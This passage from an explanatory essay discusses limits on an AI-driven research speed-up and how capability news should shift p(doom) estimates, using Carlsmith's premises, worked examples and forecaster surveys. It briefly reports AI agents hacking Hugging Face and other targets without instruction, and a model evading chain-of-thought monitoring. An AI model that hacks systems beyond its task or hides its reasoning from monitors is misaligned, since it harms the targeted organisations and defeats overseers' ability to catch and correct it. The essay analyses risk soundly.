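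More efficient software could raise that limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Forethought offers this as one reason an explosion could happen despite fixed hardware. The argument is strongest for ideas that researchers can test on small models. If they have to test an idea on a model nearly as large as the final one, and the company uses each efficiency gain to build a more capable model instead of one that needs less compute, experiments will still need as much compute as before. An attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiment compute was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If staff and compute have equal weights, doubling either one alone should increase progress by about 41%.

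#### Training time

A new model can take months to train, and AI researchers can't use its abilities until it is ready. With an *r* of 2, the doublings in the first table soon take less than three months each. If every doubling required a new model that took three months to train, no doubling could take less than three months, and ten would take almost three years instead of 20 months.

Developers could avoid some of this delay by using efficiency gains to train a model of the same size faster, but each round would then add less ability. They can also improve a finished model with further training, which can take less time than starting again.

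METR's finding weakens this objection only slightly. The three unreleased models in its study all finished training between July and October, so Anthropic was completing a new one every month or two. But Anthropic may have trained them at the same time, so each run could still have taken many months. And if progress is twice as fast as before, a company can make a larger improvement with each model instead of training models more quickly. Training time would matter more if progress became five or ten times as fast.

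#### Tasks AI cannot do

Even if AI took over most of AI research, the part left to people could limit the overall speed-up. If people still do 5% of the work and can't do it any faster, research can't speed up more than 20-fold. Choosing which problems to work on is a likely bottleneck. Checking could be another, because AI systems would produce far more code and experiments for people to review. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that companies might respond by checking less, which would remove the delay but let more errors through.

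METR's results weaken the claim that AI can't speed up research much until it can do all of it, since Anthropic's progress apparently doubled with AI working mostly as an assistant. But people still do the most important parts of the research, so relying on them may still limit the speed-up later.

Something similar can happen within the software. Suppose a model's training cost is split equally between two processes, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half. Some processes can also only be improved so far. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows as the easier improvements run out. METR's data cover only about a year of faster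 progress, which is too short to tell a spurt from a lasting acceleration.

They also think acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones. AI could rapidly get better at optimizing code and scoring well on checkable tasks without getting much better at running a business or judging a philosophical argument. Those narrow gains would be enough to keep AI research accelerating, but the result would be a lopsided system, and not necessarily superintelligence as most forecasters define it. METR's estimate can't rule this out because the index it relies on is made up largely of checkable tasks.

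#### Algorithms that pay off only at larger scale

Some improvements to algorithms do little for small models but a lot for large ones. This could explain why efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for the largest (the first two rows of the table of estimates). If much of past progress came from such improvements, it depended on companies building ever larger models, and future progress would slow when the amount of hardware stopped growing.

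Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. Let *T* be training compute and *A* the quality of the algorithms, and suppose that capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling *T* to 200 then raises capability to 40,000. If capability worked this way, automated researchers could make many discoveries that brought little benefit until their company built more data centres.

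The same evidence also has a less pessimistic reading. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build large models. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have looked for other improvements and found them. METR's finding is weak evidence on whether they would have, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout the period METR studied. Davidson still takes the objection seriously, though he counts METR's failure to see any bottlenecks as slight evidence against it.

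In practice, the supply of hardware would probably keep growing after AI took over research, which would ease the limits on experiments, training and scale. Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, creating a second, slower feedback loop. That loop depends on construction, electricity and local consent, and AI researchers can't speed up planning disputes by writing better software. Opponents of data centres got at least 20 US projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

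## How capability gains move estimates of AI catastrophe

A takeoff of a year or less would leave people little time to make AI systems safe. Evidence of faster progress therefore leads many people to raise their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. How far they should raise it depends on which catastrophe and end date their estimate covers, and on how much they had doubted that dangerous AI would arrive.

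### What p(doom) refers to

"Doom" can mean human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). One person can give these outcomes very different odds. In 2023 Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance that humans would build AI systems that take over, a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that period. A journalist could report any of these as his p(doom).

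A disaster that kills a large share of humanity need not be permanent, and a permanent loss of control need not start with a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore separates a catastrophe, *C*, from an existential outcome, *E*, in which humanity permanently loses its potential:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and a 20% chance that humanity never recovers from such a catastrophe. Suppose there is also a 3% chance that people gradually and permanently hand over control to AI without any catastrophe. The existential risk is then 5%, half the risk of catastrophe.

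Estimates of AI catastrophe are confused as often over their dates as over the events they describe. On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. That period runs to 2036, but the summary above L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives it as "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives it as "by 2030". The error may come from a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and did write "by the end of the decade". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030.

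Many well-known estimates have no date. Shendruk lists Dario Amodei at 10–25%, Elon Musk at 10–30%, Dan Hendrycks above 80% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, above 95%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes a figure of 50% for Geoffrey Hinton from a list on Wikipedia. Readers can't tell how much these people disagree without knowing which event and date each estimate refers to.

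### Carlsmith's six premises

An estimate is easier to examine when its author splits it into steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened:

risk = P(dangerous systems arrive by the date) × P(they are misaligned or misused) × P(safeguards fail) × P(the harm is irreversible)

A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The best-known premise-by-premise estimate of the risk from such systems is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which gives a rough probability for each of six premises about the world by 2070. It considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or persuasion, carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power.

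| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
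| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Better models bear most directly on the first premise. If Carlsmith had become certain of it and changed nothing else, his total would have risen from 5.1% to 7.9%. If he had become certain of the first two, it would have risen to 9.9%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, so if he was still multiplying the premises' probabilities, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises.

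Carlsmith left out misuse. Capability matters more for misuse because even a perfectly obedient system can help someone who wants to do harm. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. Most such epidemics would not threaten humanity's survival, so these figures are only an early step in calculating that risk.

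Multiplying probabilities can mislead, because people who are reluctant to call any step nearly certain will end up with a low total. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, while six at 70% give 12%. Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable" and hoped that readers would argue about the premises more than the total.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk at about 1.6% and thinks it is more likely than not below 3%. He objects that an average is misleading when the probabilities could be wrong by factors of ten or more. If the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%, for example, the average is 10.1%, which is wrong in both cases. But someone who has to act without knowing which is true should still use the average, because the 20% case contributes almost all of the expected harm.

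### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that dangerous AI will certainly arrive at some point, with a 30% chance of arriving before 2030. If it does, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, because researchers and governments will have had less time to prepare. If it arrives later, the risk is 8%. The total is

0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 8% = 11.6%

A new model then raises the chance of early arrival to 60%:

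0.60 × 20% + 0.40 × 8% = 15.2%

The chance of early arrival has doubled, which doubles the risk from early arrival from 6% to 12%. Total risk has risen by only 3.6 percentage points, because late arrival also carried risk. Two people who learned the same thing from the same model could therefore truthfully report different changes, one saying that near-term risk had doubled and the other that overall risk was up by about a third.

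So far the evidence has been only about timing. Suppose tests also show how the same model behaves. Bad behavior might raise the two risks from 20% and 8% to 25% and 10%, while better behavior than expected might instead lower them to 15% and 6%.

| Evidence about alignment | Total with a 30% chance of early arrival | Total with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Bad | 14.5% | 19.0% |
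| Good | 8.7% | 11.4% |

If there is good news about alignment, the total p(doom) falls slightly, even though dangerous AI has become twice as likely to arrive early. A benchmark score alone is therefore not enough to determine how far p(doom) should move.

Real forecasts make this calculation possible. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

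| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If these were the only two possibilities, raising the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 60% would raise the risk by 2100 from 4.4% to 6.8%, though combining medians is only approximate. Having less time to prepare explains only part of the gap between the scenarios, because if progress is slow until 2030, very dangerous AI might also never arrive this century.

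### Why only surprises count

A forecaster's current estimate should already account for the results they expect. It should equal the average of the estimates they might hold after a result comes in, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, a forecaster who is sure that next month's news will raise their p(doom) should raise it now.

Ana and Ben are two hypothetical forecasters waiting for METR's report, and both use the 20% and 8% from the example. Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that the report will find a large speed-up, while Ben thinks there is a 90% chance.

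| | Before the report | If it finds a large speed-up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: chance of early arrival | 30% | 45% | 15% |
| Ana: total risk | 11.6% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Ben: chance of early arrival | 60% | 62% | 42% |
| Ben: total risk | 15.2% | 15.4% | 13.0% |

When the report finds a large speed-up, Ana's estimate rises by 1.8 points and Ben's by only 0.2. Ben is still more worried than Ana. If the report had found no speed-up, he would have had to lower his estimate by 2.2 points.

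Mowshowitz is in Ben's position. He wrote that METR's findings led him to make only minor changes because he had "already made major ones", and that people inside the companies had been saying the same things for some time. He was surprised that so many others were surprised, including METR's own team. Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and much bigger than the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

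A big update shows an earlier mistake only if the forecaster ignored evidence that was already available. Mowshowitz's further claim, that anyone making a major update now had probably made a mistake earlier, therefore doesn't follow. Ana gave a large speed-up a 50% chance, which may have been reasonable on the public evidence, and she still had to raise her estimate. Some evidence was available, though, since Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks before.

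Earlier releases divided people in the same way. When o3 did very well on ARC-AGI in December 2024, some readers who had trusted Chollet's doubts about language models called it a huge update. Others had never relied on that benchmark and changed their views little. Both reactions could be reasonable, but they concerned when AGI would arrive, which is only the first step in estimating the chance of catastrophe.

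Hubinger's post came six days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, but he didn't blame current models, whose risk he called "low". According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he was worried about superintelligence from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening "faster than we thought". The pace seems to have surprised him, but without an earlier figure from him, nobody can tell how much it moved his estimate. The Hornet, a business newsletter, accepted after Astra's launch that models now match people in cognitive reasoning, but argued that the risk isn't "existential" yet because no model has enough influence over the physical world. The two views are compatible because The Hornet was assessing today's models, while Hubinger was worried about the next decade.

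### How published estimates have changed

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the blogger Robins (2026) explains in unusual detail why his estimate rose from 3.38% a year earlier. He starts with his own estimate of the main arguments, which rose from 37.5% to 42.2%. He now thinks it less likely that AGI is far off, and less likely that an intelligent AI would be moral. Partly offsetting these changes, he raised from 20% to 30% the chance that people would catch and stop a dangerous system.

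He then combines his estimate with the superforecasters' median of 0.88% by 2050, giving theirs a weight of 60%:

0.88% + 0.4 × (42.22% − 0.88%) = 17.42%

In 2025 he instead cut his own estimate more than tenfold, partly because officials and AI developers seemed calm. Applying the new method to the old 37.5% gives about 15.5%, so about 12 points of the 14-point rise came from changing his method and only about 2 from a year of new evidence. His average also combines estimates of two different events, because the superforecasters were estimating the chance that more than 10% of people would die.

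| Estimate made | Source | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | About 5%; more than 10% from May 2022 |
| 2022 | Existential-risk experts, Forecasting Research Institute tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 4.75% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%; mean 16.2% |
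| May–June 2026 | Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Medians 0.1%; 0.88%; 2.4% |
| August 2026 | Robins | Doom, broadly defined | About 2050 | 17.42% |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 2036 | More than 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 2.13% for a catastrophe of the same size by 2100, so their estimate has barely changed in four years. The two groups had different members, but the stability is still odd. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks. Such a large surprise should have changed their estimate, unless they also saw reassuring evidence or think the risk depends very little on how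 soon AI becomes capable.

### Arguments for a higher estimate

Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems. Optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed about this, even though they gave very different probabilities of catastrophe. Faster progress also leaves less time to act on warnings, which weakens the usual reply that smaller disasters will come first and force governments to act. The panel does expect such disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

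A fast takeoff would increase the danger, because systems could become much more capable between safety tests. But Davidson's analysis showed that it is still unclear whether the speed-up will compound. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance should count only a fifth of the extra danger it would bring.

The incidents of 2026 are a different kind of evidence because they bear on alignment and safeguards. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do, according to the L.A. Times. Within a few weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI tools had also carried out hacks, CBS News reports. These incidents make it much harder to believe that agents would break out of their tests only in contrived experiments.

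The best reply is that people discovered the incidents, disclosed them and tightened their controls. The reported damage was also far below the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Robins counts the incidents as evidence for both sides. They show that intelligent systems will do things they describe as wrong, but also that problems can appear gradually, while people can still respond. The first lesson seems more likely to hold for future systems, because catching these agents doesn't show that developers would catch more capable ones, which might hide their actions better.

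### Arguments for a lower or unchanged estimate

Developers may notice a dangerous plan in a model's chain of thought before the model carries it out. That lowers the risk only as long as the chain of thought reflects what the model is doing. GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring in some tests, which suggests that developers may not be able to keep relying on this safeguard.

AI could also speed up safety research. If it helps safety researchers as much as everyone else, fewer years to prepare need not mean less safety work gets done. Suppose that at the old pace dangerous AI is four years away and the necessary safety work would take six. If both go twice as fast, dangerous AI arrives in two years and the safety work takes three, so it finishes one year late instead of two. If only capability research doubles its pace, the safety work finishes four years late. This is a serious possibility, because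 developers can easily check whether a model scores higher but not whether it would stay honest once it was more capable than its testers. Hubinger, who works on this problem, wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

The political response has been stronger than many people expected. In July, more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mowshowitz wrote on 9 November that full recursive self-improvement within a year would probably kill everyone. By 26 November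 he was thankful that people were rallying to prevent this and that we do not "yet seem doomed" (Mowshowitz, 2026, in *AI #196*).

But a restriction on foreigners doesn't help if a developer can't control its own model, and it can weaken outside testing. According to CBS News, Anthropic had not shared Claude Mythos 5.1 with security bodies outside the United States, including the UK's AI Security Institute. Companies can also become less sure of their own safety as their models improve. International Business Times reports that in August Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low but was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

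### Whether the numbers are reliable enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that governments should not act on such estimates. It considers three ways to justify a probability and rejects each of them. An insurer can count past accidents, but AI has caused no extinctions to count, and no other event is similar enough to use instead. An astronomer can calculate the odds of an asteroid strike from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which the essay regards as a guess that looks more precise than it is.

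By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had known answers, so the institute could compare forecasters' accuracy with their views on long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about that risk, and accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of existential risk. We therefore can't yet use a good record to decide whose p(doom) to trust.

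Agreement among estimates is also weak evidence, since a figure can look like a consensus simply because people quote it often. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the question from the researchers' 2023 survey. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of researchers. The models probably repeated what people had written, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

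Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can still be useful for policy because they let others check who makes accurate predictions about AI, and because they complement tools such as scenario planning. The argument about checking accuracy is sound for events that people will survive to assess, such as AI causing $100 billion of damage. It is weaker for extinction, especially given the institute's finding about accuracy.

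Carlsmith has a better answer, which is that people who try to influence the future are betting on what it will be like, whether or not they write down the odds. A government that ignores the risk because nobody can measure it is acting as if the risk were small, and it has no better data for that assumption than Hubinger has for his estimate.

How much the unreliability of these estimates matters depends on the decision. Suppose outside audits of AI companies are worth requiring if the risk of catastrophe is above 0.5%, and a five-year pause is worthwhile only if the risk is above 8%. The superforecasters' 2.4% and Hubinger's 10% are both high enough to justify the audits, so the government doesn't need to know which is closer to the truth. Only Hubinger's figure would justify the pause, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that neither estimate is good enough to settle that decision.
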